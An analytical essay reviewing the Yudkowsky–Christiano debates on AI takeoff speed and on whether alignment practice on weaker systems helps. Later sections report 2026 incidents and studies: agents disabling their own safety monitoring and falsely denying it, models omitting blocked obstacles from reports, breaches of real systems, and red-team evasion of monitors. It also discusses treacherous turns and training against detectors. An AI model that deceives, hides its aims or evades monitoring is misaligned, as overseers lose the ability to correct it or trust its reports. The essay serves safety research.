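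| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 21 years | 3.4% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The first row is close to the present, as the International Monetary Fund forecast in January 2026 that growth would be 3.3 per cent that year. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), adds that Christiano expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

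Yudkowsky went through the essay in the chatroom on 14 September. He complained that it described fast takeoff as growth that leaps from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent, whereas he expected ordinary growth until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was happy to say that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI converting the solar system into something else counts as that one-year doubling.

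### From earlier hominids to humans

Yudkowsky's most frequent example was human evolution. He thought that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the planet.

Christiano answered, much as Ngo did, that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building things. Alexander compares this to a company that forgets to have a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI companies want useful products from the beginning, so Christiano expected them to make their systems useful as early as they could.

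Yudkowsky thought the example was still relevant. Evolution adds a few genes at a time, yet it produced a creature that could master many new subjects at once. He concluded that some designs for minds become much more general after a small change, whatever the designer's goal. He granted that gradient descent might reach such a design more smoothly, since it can learn huge numbers of shallow patterns on the way. But he wanted to know how the route would differ, and Christiano had mostly explained why it might.

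On 21 September Cotra asked Yudkowsky how much of this depended on humans being more than chimpanzees with larger brains. He said intelligence would be less frightening if enlarging the same kind of brain had brought predictable gains, but he would then have expected elephants or large dinosaurs to reach human-level intelligence first, because a big brain is a relatively small burden for a big animal. Christiano replied that brain size had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds, so whatever made humans possible must have begun long before their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky partly agreed, estimating that about 95 per cent of the improvements in brain design that separate humans from dinosaurs were in place by the time of that split.

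In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), Shulman leaned towards explaining human intelligence through brain size, experience and motivation, but said the evidence did not settle it. He noted that in rodents, brain mass scales as the number of neurons to the power of 1.6, and in primates to the power of about 1.1. To get ten times as many neurons, a rodent needs a brain about 40 times as heavy, and a primate one about 13 times as heavy. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, probably to control the trunk. The human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's. Shulman added that intelligence is less useful to an animal that grazes or has no hands.

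The next day Cotra asked why, if evolution made its great discovery somewhere between dinosaurs and primates, the matching discovery in AI should still lie ahead. This seems to be the hardest question for Yudkowsky here. The discovery might have been neural networks, or the method for training them that spread in the 1980s, and the field might already be in the long stretch of scaling up. That possibility removes much of the reason for expecting one more big invention first, but the hominid example still stands, because evolution's period of scaling up ended very abruptly from the point of view of every other species.

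### AlphaGo, aeroplanes and bombs

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, five months later. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had guessed that programs might need about another decade to reach that level. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo had surprised people who reasoned like Christiano. Christiano said he hadn't been especially surprised, and he was irritated at being faulted for a prediction he had never made.

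On 21 September Christiano compared AlphaGo with the earlier trend in Go programs. They had improved by roughly one stone, the unit of handicap in Go, each year since 1980. The AlphaGo that won in 2015 was about four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, which was close to the trend. By DeepMind's ratings, the best later version was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. The old rate was about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five. After adjusting down for factors such as faster computers, Christiano's best guess was that progress was ten years ahead of the trend, up from his estimate of five years earlier that day.

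So there was a jump, and it was larger than he had first thought. He attributed it to funding, since individual programmers had written most earlier Go programs before a large, well-funded laboratory took an interest. He expected no similar jump in a field where companies had already spent trillions of dollars. Shulman had used the same kind of analysis at the time and won a bet on AlphaGo in its match against Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky remembered expert forecasters giving AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance of winning that match. A reader later checked two public forecasting sites and found odds of about 65 per cent on both.

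Yudkowsky's other examples were the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the atomic bomb. The Wrights built prototypes before the one that worked, but none flew at even a fifth of its speed. Christiano replied that the first aeroplane barely mattered, and that by the time aeroplanes were good enough to change anything, a whole industry was improving them. He called the bomb the most extreme case he could think of and admitted that it was a real jump. But it took years and tens of billions of dollars to build, and the United States already accounted for about a third of the world's spending on munitions. Shulman added that the big gains in destruction per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade.

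Shulman also cited AI Impacts, a research group that had searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It found ten large, well-documented ones in 38 trends, which it had picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps. One was in the time needed to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been gaining range gradually for years, but this had no effect on the record crossing time until 1919, when one could make the whole trip without stopping, far faster than any ship.

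These cases leave open whether many groups will be working on the last steps towards dangerous AI. In a comment on 15 September, Yudkowsky said he thought Christiano had to assume that nobody could spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He thought this had rarely been true in the history of invention, because popular forecasts usually point slightly in the wrong direction. He allowed that AI might turn out to resemble the chip industry, with thousands of small improvements and everybody pursuing the same ones, but he expected people to die in that world too.

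### When a smooth cause has an abrupt effect

Yudkowsky agreed that something is always continuous if one looks closely enough, but objected that it may not be the thing people care about. He used a nuclear pile as a comparison. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost none after 10,000 rounds. If the average is 1.001, they grow to about 22 million. An engineer who tracked only the average number of new neutrons per neutron would see it change by a fifth of one per cent.

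Self-improvement might work the same way. An AI that can almost improve itself might make no progress, while a slightly better one improves very quickly. Christiano thought the transition would be much more gradual. In a simple version of his view, people double the output of AI about once a year, and AI takes over that work once it can do it about as fast as people can. The next doubling might then take six months and the one after that three. He asked why AI would overtake people only when it could double its capability in ten seconds, rather than when doubling took it a year.

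Cotra compared the two views by asking how long a given AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence without help. GPT-3 never would. Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought that some future AI could do it in a finite time. Christiano expected that time to be very long at first and then to shrink, perhaps by half each year at the current pace. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings. Yudkowsky thought the time might already be short for the first AI that could do it. Christiano agreed that this was probably the important disagreement, and neither had a measurement that could settle it.

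### Regulation and the missing boom

Another reason Yudkowsky expected no economic warning was that he thought rich countries had made most large improvements illegal or very slow. Scientists could design a vaccine in a day, he said, and then people waited for permission to use it. Similarly, an AI that could plan houses cheaply would not be allowed to build them. He therefore expected slow human institutions to keep GDP on trend until an AI was strong enough to ignore them.

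Christiano and Cotra replied that they expected the boom to start in computer chips, data centres, factories and software, rather than in housing or medicine. Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars and could legally use robots. Software was worth nearly half a trillion, and few rules governed how companies wrote it. Warehouses, sales and much of finance were also fairly open to AI. He expected a human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, but thought a lot of economic value would "leak out" earlier from AIs that were less general and had far more experience than any person.

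Yudkowsky objected that this listed many favorable factors without saying how much to discount for things going wrong. Shulman answered that the historical growth figures already include the usual amount of stupidity, so AI would suffer the usual losses and still be enormous. That is a fair reply if the losses are proportional. Yudkowsky suspected that the obstacles tend to block an invention entirely unless it is designed cleverly enough to get around the rules, as Bitcoin was with the laws on digital money.

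Ordinary growth is also no reassurance on Yudkowsky's view, because he expected GDP to look normal. A surge in GDP would support Christiano's view, but Yudkowsky could be shown right only at the very end, which made growth awkward to bet on.

### One result, two readings

On 3 November Yudkowsky posted a new result that he thought might be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" for current AI. A system called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. MuZero, the DeepMind system it built on, had used 200 million. If the two had played equally well, this would have been a 2,000-fold improvement in data efficiency in the branch of research that Yudkowsky considered closest to AGI.

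MuZero played better than EfficientZero after its much longer training, but the EfficientZero team had compared the systems at 100,000 frames each. Shah pointed out that on this comparison EfficientZero scored a little under three times as well as the previous best. Yudkowsky objected that scores were a poor measure of efficiency, and that a better one was how many frames the older method would need to catch up. The researcher Gwern Branwen estimated that it would need about four times as many.

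Christiano did not find that remarkable. He guessed that earlier methods had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain fitted the pattern. MuZero had never been the best system for learning from so few frames. A small academic group held that record, and combining its method with MuZero's would already have beaten both. Ngo asked why DeepMind, which cared about Atari and about learning from little data, had left such an easy improvement to others. Christiano guessed that DeepMind had not cared much about this particular test. Barnes asked a friend there, who said they had tried the idea before they were interested in using less data, found that it didn't help, and mostly ignored it for a while. DeepMind also had similar work of its own, which it published almost immediately.

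Karnofsky then asked why the conversation hadn't stopped when the 2,000-fold gain became a fourfold one. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have. On 26 November he awarded Christiano a "Bayes point", a little credit for the better prediction, and admitted that he had rushed to share exciting news without checking it.

But he didn't think one point counted for much. If progress is mostly smooth with an occasional leap, Christiano will look right in most weeks and Yudkowsky will recover his lost points once every year or two. Suppose Christiano gives a jump in some field a 3 per cent chance and Yudkowsky gives it 10 per cent. An uneventful result favours Christiano by 97 to 90, and a jump favours Yudkowsky by 10 to 3, so it takes about 16 uneventful results to cancel one jump. Counting memorable examples is therefore unfair to Christiano, as he complained, and a few years without a jump don't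 prove much against Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view required the research leading to world-changing AI to be mainstream, with no neglected area that could produce a sudden leap. Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected anything close to transformative AI to have far more people and money behind it than the language models of 2021, and thousands of times more than research on learning Atari games in two hours.

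### Smoothness, time and useful feedback

Suppose an AI company tests each new model's ability to escape human control, and the chance that an attempt would succeed doubles every month, from 1 per cent to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 per cent. The increase is smooth, but it gives the company only about six months' warning, which is too little if its researchers need a year to fix a problem.

If the chance doubled every year instead, they would have six years. But if the model wants to escape and will try only when it is 90 per cent sure of succeeding, it will behave perfectly throughout those years. The chance rises smoothly and the company has plenty of time, but it sees no bad behaviour to learn from. Yudkowsky had this sort of case in mind when he said that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean would wait, whereas one able to hide everything would strike.

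Christiano's argument is mostly about the first of these three things, smoothness, and partly about the second. His own figures show that smooth progress can still be very fast. If doublings take six months, then three, then six weeks and so on, all of them together take a year. The process can't go on forever, but most of the warning has to come before AI takes over the research. Alexander made the same point about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), writing that Mount Everest is continuous but nobody would want to ski down it. In Davidson's model, about three years pass between AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them, and much stronger AI follows within a year.

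Christiano thought a slow takeoff could still be dangerous. On 21 September he called the danger from misaligned AI "nearly totally orthogonal" to the speed of takeoff, although a fast takeoff makes early preparation more valuable. He put the chance that he would one day look at the state of alignment and think "oh no this is bad" at perhaps 50 per cent. Yudkowsky allowed that some earlier AI might partly understand its situation and start avoiding behaviour its operators would notice. He expected the operators to be pleased with the AI, or to see the problem and fail to fix it. The two could therefore disagree about how gradually AI would improve and still agree that people might fail to use any warning they got.

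### What researchers have measured since

During the first debate, Yudkowsky asked what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, later found a usable answer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks that mostly involved software, and gave the same tasks to AI systems. They estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that each system could complete with a 50% success rate. This "time horizon" grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months.

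That looks like the gradual progress Christiano expected. Results from six years of research, with many changes of method, fall close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But the line has since become steeper. At the old rate, the best horizon in February 2026 would have been just under three hours. METR estimated more than ten hours, with a wide margin of error because it had few tasks that long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that an index combining many benchmarks also sped up, rising nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

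The acceleration came at about the time that laboratories began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. In 2021 Yudkowsky had asked Shulman what would persuade him that Yudkowsky was right. Shulman named huge kinks in the graphs of AI performance on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The kinks would have to come from a single discovery much bigger than the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and not from more spending. The new training method bent the graphs, but competitors copied it within months and spending was also rising steeply. This fell well short of what Shulman had asked for, but it was enough to make a careful extrapolation from 2024 badly wrong by 2026, which matters to anyone who hoped to use the trend as a warning.

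Christiano had also suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls. In 2021 he expected it to take more than a year to halve for most tasks. The nearest available figure is the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that this price had been falling about 13-fold a year. For a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science, it fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. Christiano was talking about the computing power needed to train a model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but much cheaper models now match a new ability very soon after it first appears. If the same happens with a dangerous ability, the period in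 which only a few companies have it will be short.

The economy has behaved more as Yudkowsky expected. World growth is still near 3 per cent, well below the 9 per cent needed to double output in eight years.

This doesn't show that regulation is the cause, since AI could be too new or still too unreliable to do more. It also supports Yudkowsky only in part, because the industry itself has grown as Christiano predicted. Yudkowsky had said that once spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, an onlooker should begin to lean towards Christiano. By 2026 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres. Christiano's assumption that the field would become crowded has held up well so far, but the crowded field hasn't yet transformed the wider economy as he expected.

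Christiano expected AI's progress in AI research itself to matter most, and he thought AIs would be mediocre at it before they were great. That describes 2026 quite well. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 choose the experiments for eight open-ended research tasks. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published the same month, reported much weaker results from two models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

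AI is well ahead of people at one part of research and far behind at another. Whether this makes a whole laboratory faster depends on the slowest part of the research. Yudkowsky teased Christiano about this in 2021, asking whether an AI that sped up everything except the journal editors would count. Christiano said he meant the improvement in total output, with all real bottlenecks included. Outsiders can't easily measure that improvement, since most of the relevant work happens inside a few companies.

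*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, concluded that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. This was the group's main evidence that powerful AI would arrive much sooner than it had forecast. All the forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed things down a great deal. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

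These are forecasts, and they rest heavily on one estimate. If they are roughly right, the research did speed up step by step, as Christiano said it would, but his test of world output may still fail. If output first doubled within a year in 2029, a four-year doubling that finished before then would have to cover 2025 to 2028. With growth of about 3 per cent in each of the first two years, the world economy would need to grow by about 37 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. The time needed to build factories and power stations may well delay the one-year doubling, leaving more time for a slower one to come first. Christiano saw this difficulty in 2021, when Yudkowsky asked what would happen to his prediction if the critical events came in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that some of its important assumptions would have failed, and that he "wouldn't put much stock in it at that point".

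## Can work on weaker systems prepare for the first dangerous one?

If AI improves gradually, researchers will be able to study many systems that are nearly strong enough to take over before anyone builds one that is. On 7 November 2021 the participants discussed how much researchers could learn from those systems. Ngo said that in his own debate with Yudkowsky, he had kept asking whether something was impossible, and Yudkowsky had kept answering that it was possible but really hard. Yudkowsky added that it was hard "to do correctly on your first try when a failed attempt kills you".

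### Two meanings of the first-try premise

Yudkowsky had said much the same in the first session, with Ngo. He expected people to die because they could not get certain dangerous things right on the first try, before easier technologies spread and killed them anyway. Shah now wondered whether this premise was the crux of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. The two never quite settled the question, but Shah separated two claims that are easy to confuse.

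Two claims need separate arguments here. The first is that when people first build a superintelligence they can't control, they die if they have failed to align it. Shah thought this was clearly true. The second is that nothing people try on systems they *can* control will tell them much about that moment. Shah mostly disagreed with this, and said that if Yudkowsky and Soares believed it, that would explain much of their confidence in doom. The first claim doesn't imply the second. A skydiver can't repeat a jump after her parachute fails, but she can drop the same parachute with a sandbag a hundred times beforehand.

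Shah could see three arguments for the claim that weaker systems offer no practice for aligning the first dangerous one. Weaker systems might respond well to alignment methods only because they lack the core of general intelligence, so the methods would fail on a system that had it. Or they might already be misaligned and do what people want only to survive until they can win, a scenario known as a treacherous turn. He later added that a fast takeoff would leave little time to study the last systems before the dangerous one.

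Soares had explained the difficulty with feigned good behaviour earlier that day. A young, weak AI might accept correction because it is corrigible, because it is pursuing what is good and the correction helps, or because it is pursuing something else and calculates that accepting the correction is better than risking a shutdown. All three AIs respond to correction in the same way. Shah suggested a fourth possibility, that the AI might accept correction out of a fixed habit it had not yet outgrown.

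The argument about a missing core and the argument about feigning can't both apply fully to the same system. An AI without general intelligence would be poor at keeping up a long deception. An AI that can keep one up has much of what makes the dangerous system dangerous, so it is a good subject for research if people can catch it deceiving them. Pessimists can still say that early systems are too simple to teach researchers much and that later ones are too clever. But there should be systems in between that sometimes try to deceive people and are bad at it. How much researchers can learn depends heavily on how long that intermediate period lasts.

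### What the Dartmouth project taught

Yudkowsky did not accept the no-practice claim in its extreme form. He told Shah that early failures do teach something, and gave the example of the Dartmouth project. In 1955, four scientists proposed that ten researchers spend a summer at Dartmouth College making major progress towards machines that think. When the project failed to produce strong AI, they learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but they did not learn the right way to build AGI in 1957.

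This is a reasonable description of one failed summer. But AI researchers went on failing for decades, and together those failures taught people how to build the systems of 2021. The example suggests that experiments eventually show how to solve a problem if people can run enough of them. It doesn't show how many experiments alignment would need, or whether people will have time to run that many.

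Yudkowsky's favourite example of a lesson that took decades to learn is "use ReLUs instead of sigmoids". He often imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple methods that really work, and he told Ngo that it would be full of advice like this. ReLUs and sigmoids are functions that an artificial neuron applies to its input. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. When training passes an error signal back through the network, the signal therefore shrinks by at least a factor of four at each layer, unless the weights on the connections between neurons make up for it. Without that compensation, at most a sixteenth of the signal is left after two layers, which is tolerable, but less than a millionth is left after ten, so the early layers hardly learn. The ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope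 is 1 for positive inputs, so for those it passes the signal on at full strength.

Someone who had only ever trained two-layer networks would have had no reason to give up the sigmoid. Yudkowsky expects the alignment methods used on the first dangerous AI to be like sigmoids, in that they will work on weak systems and fail on strong ones. But anyone who calculated the sigmoid's slope could have predicted its failure in deep networks, and the computer scientist Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in 1991, long before such networks were common. People can learn far more about a large system by understanding why a small one works than by watching it work. So whether work on weaker systems can prepare people for the first dangerous one depends partly on whether they will understand those systems or only test them.

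### The warning sign that nobody could fix

On 6 November Yudkowsky had described what he thought would happen when a weaker system did misbehave. He continued the story of the scaled-up MuZero, which learns from games, text and robot tasks. While its makers debate whether to let it trade stocks, their researchers keep finding ways to get more out of it with less computing power. It then starts visibly trying to manipulate the people it talks to, which causes "an enormous fuss". Yudkowsky warned that humanity dies with an unrealistic amount of dignity in this version, and that it dies much faster in the realistic one.

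Shah could see how this would end in catastrophe if the early manipulation did not worry the programmers. Yudkowsky expected it to worry them. He set the story at DeepMind, where he assumed at least one person had read his work, and he was willing to suppose that its head, Demis Hassabis, understood the danger. He thought the company would recognize the manipulation as a warning sign and could remove it, but would have no way to fix the underlying problem. Meanwhile, AGI would be getting easier for others to build, so even a company that understood the danger could only "wait for somebody else to destroy the world instead".

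Removing a sign of a problem is often easy. Suppose the company penalises the model whenever it sends a manipulative message, and such messages disappear from its tests. The training may have removed whatever planning led to them, or it may have taught the model which messages get noticed. The company can't tell which happened by counting manipulative messages, because the count falls to zero in both cases.

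Shah agreed that they would be in trouble if alignment were as hard as Yudkowsky believed and nobody had already arranged to stop companies racing one another. But the scenario assumes that no real fix is available, so it shows only why a warning would be useless in that case. If researchers have a fair chance of finding a real fix within a year, the warning would prompt them to look for it, and the outcome would then depend on whether their rivals are more than a year behind.

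### Looking inside the network

One way to tell a fix from a patch is to look at what the network is doing internally. Yudkowsky opened the same conversation by complaining that optimists never make their proposals concrete. He said that someone who talks vaguely about AI "helping" can imagine it designing nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He asked Shah what a safe, narrow AI would do to help with alignment.

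Shah described three AI assistants. The first inspects a network, runs experiments and gives its neurons names that people can understand. A name might be a short phrase, a picture, or a paragraph if the network has discovered a new scientific concept. The second works out how the named parts fit together and rewrites the whole network as readable code. The third searches for inputs that make the network misbehave, which developers could use for adversarial training or hold back to test their other methods. Shah thought an AI could become very good at connecting a network's activity with human concepts without being especially general or doing much planning. He also mentioned help with literature reviews, and Yudkowsky answered that if those could save the world, people should already be spending $50 million on them.

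Yudkowsky took the other proposals more seriously, but he had thought of many like them. He said that if somebody could test 60 of his ideas and the usual 5 per cent worked, they would have three that worked. He still expected to die, because better tools would only leave people "looking at stronger evidence that our systems are planning to kill us", with no way to build a system that wasn't. Shah pointed out that training on bad inputs does change the system, though he expected Yudkowsky to call it one more trick with the formula that scores the network. They were picturing the same tools, which Shah took as a sign that the tools weren't the crux of their disagreement. Shah thought the tools would reduce the risk significantly, while Yudkowsky thought people would still need a miracle.

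Researchers have since built something close to the assistant that names neurons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. One copy is given a long list of numbers recording the model's internal activity at some moment, and describes them in words. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry real information. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

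Yudkowsky had predicted this sort of tool fairly accurately when he told Shah that people would use gradient descent to get "alleged natural-language translations" of parts of the network. The word "alleged" is fair, because nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true. A description could leave out or garble anything that matters little to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

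Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards work that should improve safety within about six to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. The assistant that turns a whole network into readable code is therefore unlikely for now. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on partial translations of a model's activity, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. It needs them partly because the easier and more common method, reading the reasoning that models write out, is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

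Monitoring fits Yudkowsky's description, since it reveals danger without removing it. The other use Lindsey describes is tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes. That would go further and vindicate Shah, because a company that knows which part of its training produced a behaviour can leave that part out next time. As of December 2026, Anthropic was using its tools to investigate incidents that had already happened. This is a start, but explaining one incident does not yet give the company a method for building its next model.

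Yudkowsky had raised another problem in June 2022, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. If developers train a model against a detector of bad thoughts, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses. Suppose ten lines of thought lead a model to deceive people, and the detector recognises nine. Training penalises those nine until they disappear, but it doesn't penalise the tenth. The detector then finds nothing wrong, even though the model still has a line of thought that leads it to deceive people.

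Christiano thought objections like this one were aimed at a particular way of using the tools. He replied to the list the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, arguing that predicting whether a line of research will fail requires considering every way future researchers might carry it out. They could, for example, keep the detector out of training and use it only as a test. This helps, but less than it first appears to, because if a model fails the test, the company will change the training and try again, and after enough rounds it will have selected for models that pass.

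### The essays of June 2022

Yudkowsky came close to making the first-try premise his main argument in the list, writing that it is "where practically all of the real lethality comes from", although in 2021 he had objected to talk of a "main argument". The premise is that the AI has to be aligned the first time it operates at a dangerous level. His examples of a dangerous AI include one that can build a nanosystem with its operators' permission, one that can get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients, and one that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

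He accepted that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, and he didn't think the problem was impossible. He thought ordinary science would solve it given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he said that a time limit alone, or having only one try, would be a terrible challenge by historical standards, and that people face both.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that researchers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could learn from experiments and failures before then. He complained that Yudkowsky often switches between saying there are no retries and saying there is no useful practice. Researchers already had small models of alignment failures, unmet standards of interpretability, and open theoretical questions, and he expected them to learn a great deal from all of these by trial and error. He worried instead that companies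 can build valuable products without solving alignment, so they aren't forced to solve it and don't get clear feedback about which experiments resemble the real problem. He concluded that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one.

Christiano's distinction is useful because it separates what people could learn from what they will bother to learn. It also brings him closer to Yudkowsky than the tone of the two essays suggests. In the warning-sign scenario, everybody dies if no fix exists, and in Christiano's version they may also die because people settled for a patch that was good enough to ship.

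The essays also differ on which problems will show up early. Yudkowsky argued that many will not appear in weaker systems. One of these is an AI's tendency to fool people by appearing more aligned than it is. He reasoned that if this tendency emerges about midway among the problems of superintelligence, around half of them will first appear after some AI has begun hiding things. An AI might not have a real chance to kill its programmers and get away with it until it is already fully dangerous. Researchers could try to produce these problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all of them, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still worked on the real ones.

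Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance, and that the overall odds don't change because deception can hide other problems. If they have a 50 per cent chance of solving deception, and a 50 per cent chance of solving everything else once they can see it, they survive a quarter of the time. In the cases where deception hides the other problems, they have already failed to solve deception and will die whatever those problems are. The arithmetic is right, but survival then depends heavily on solving deception. A company can stop if it knows it has not solved deception, but if it wrongly believes it has, it will trust its own tests and continue.

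Yudkowsky also thought that moving from a low level of intelligence to a high one would be a drastic change from anything in training. Christiano saw no need for one big leap, because developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence slowly increases. He expected this to limit how much an AI could hide, since developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against any AI that conceals what it can do. That seems a good argument against hidden abilities but a weak one against hidden aims, since an AI can do excellent work while it waits for a chance to act on them. Continuous training makes each increase in intelligence small, but one of those increases still takes the AI from being unable to defeat people to being able to, and nobody can train it on what happens after that.

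### Before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI can neither kill everyone nor stop people from changing its goals, and "after", when it could do both. Engineers have to develop their methods before the gap and still rely on them after it. The book compares this problem to work on space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. As in rocketry and codebreaking, which Yudkowsky used as comparisons in 2021, careful people in these fields keep encountering failures that their tests missed.

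In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the idea of a single try makes most sense if AI improves very suddenly, and that the book barely argues that it will. If AI improves slowly, people can learn from each system before building the next. Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument doesn't need sudden improvement, because there will be a first AI able to take over however slowly AI improves.

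Harms and Collier are mostly defending different claims. Harms is right that slow progress doesn't provide a retry, but Collier is right that it provides practice. The book's title is close to certain only if that practice is of little use. Barnett and colleagues' complaint that stories of doom are unfalsifiable applies to the no-retry claim, because nobody can test it and report the result. But researchers can test whether practice helps by using what they know about today's models to predict in writing how the next generation will misbehave. If such predictions keep failing, Yudkowsky's view gains support before any catastrophe.

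### What the companies did in 2026

In 2026 the companies had real warning signs to respond to. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

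OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which Axios covered in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and the company reviews each model before internal use and again before release.

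Yudkowsky's scenario didn't include a company halting its most important work over a warning sign, so the halt counts somewhat against the scenario. The changes also remove one cause of the incident, since a model without an internet connection can't misuse one, but they don't address why a model would. Eleven days is long enough to cut off the internet but probably too short to work out why a model behaves as it does. Containment is sensible because it keeps the model where it can do little harm, but it doesn't show how the model would act outside.

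OpenAI also closed a gap in the monitoring of its own agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of attempts to get past that monitoring. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and they found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. This matters because developers can't learn from failures they don't see, so neglecting to monitor weaker systems would make the no-practice claim true.

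In another case, OpenAI treated a symptom rather than its cause. In two of its tests, the GPT-6.2 models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that extra instructions in Codex, by then the name of its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This helps programmers, but the models presumably still have the tendency when they don't get those instructions. In two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. Without one, the company can't know whether any change it makes will address the cause.

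A warning can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

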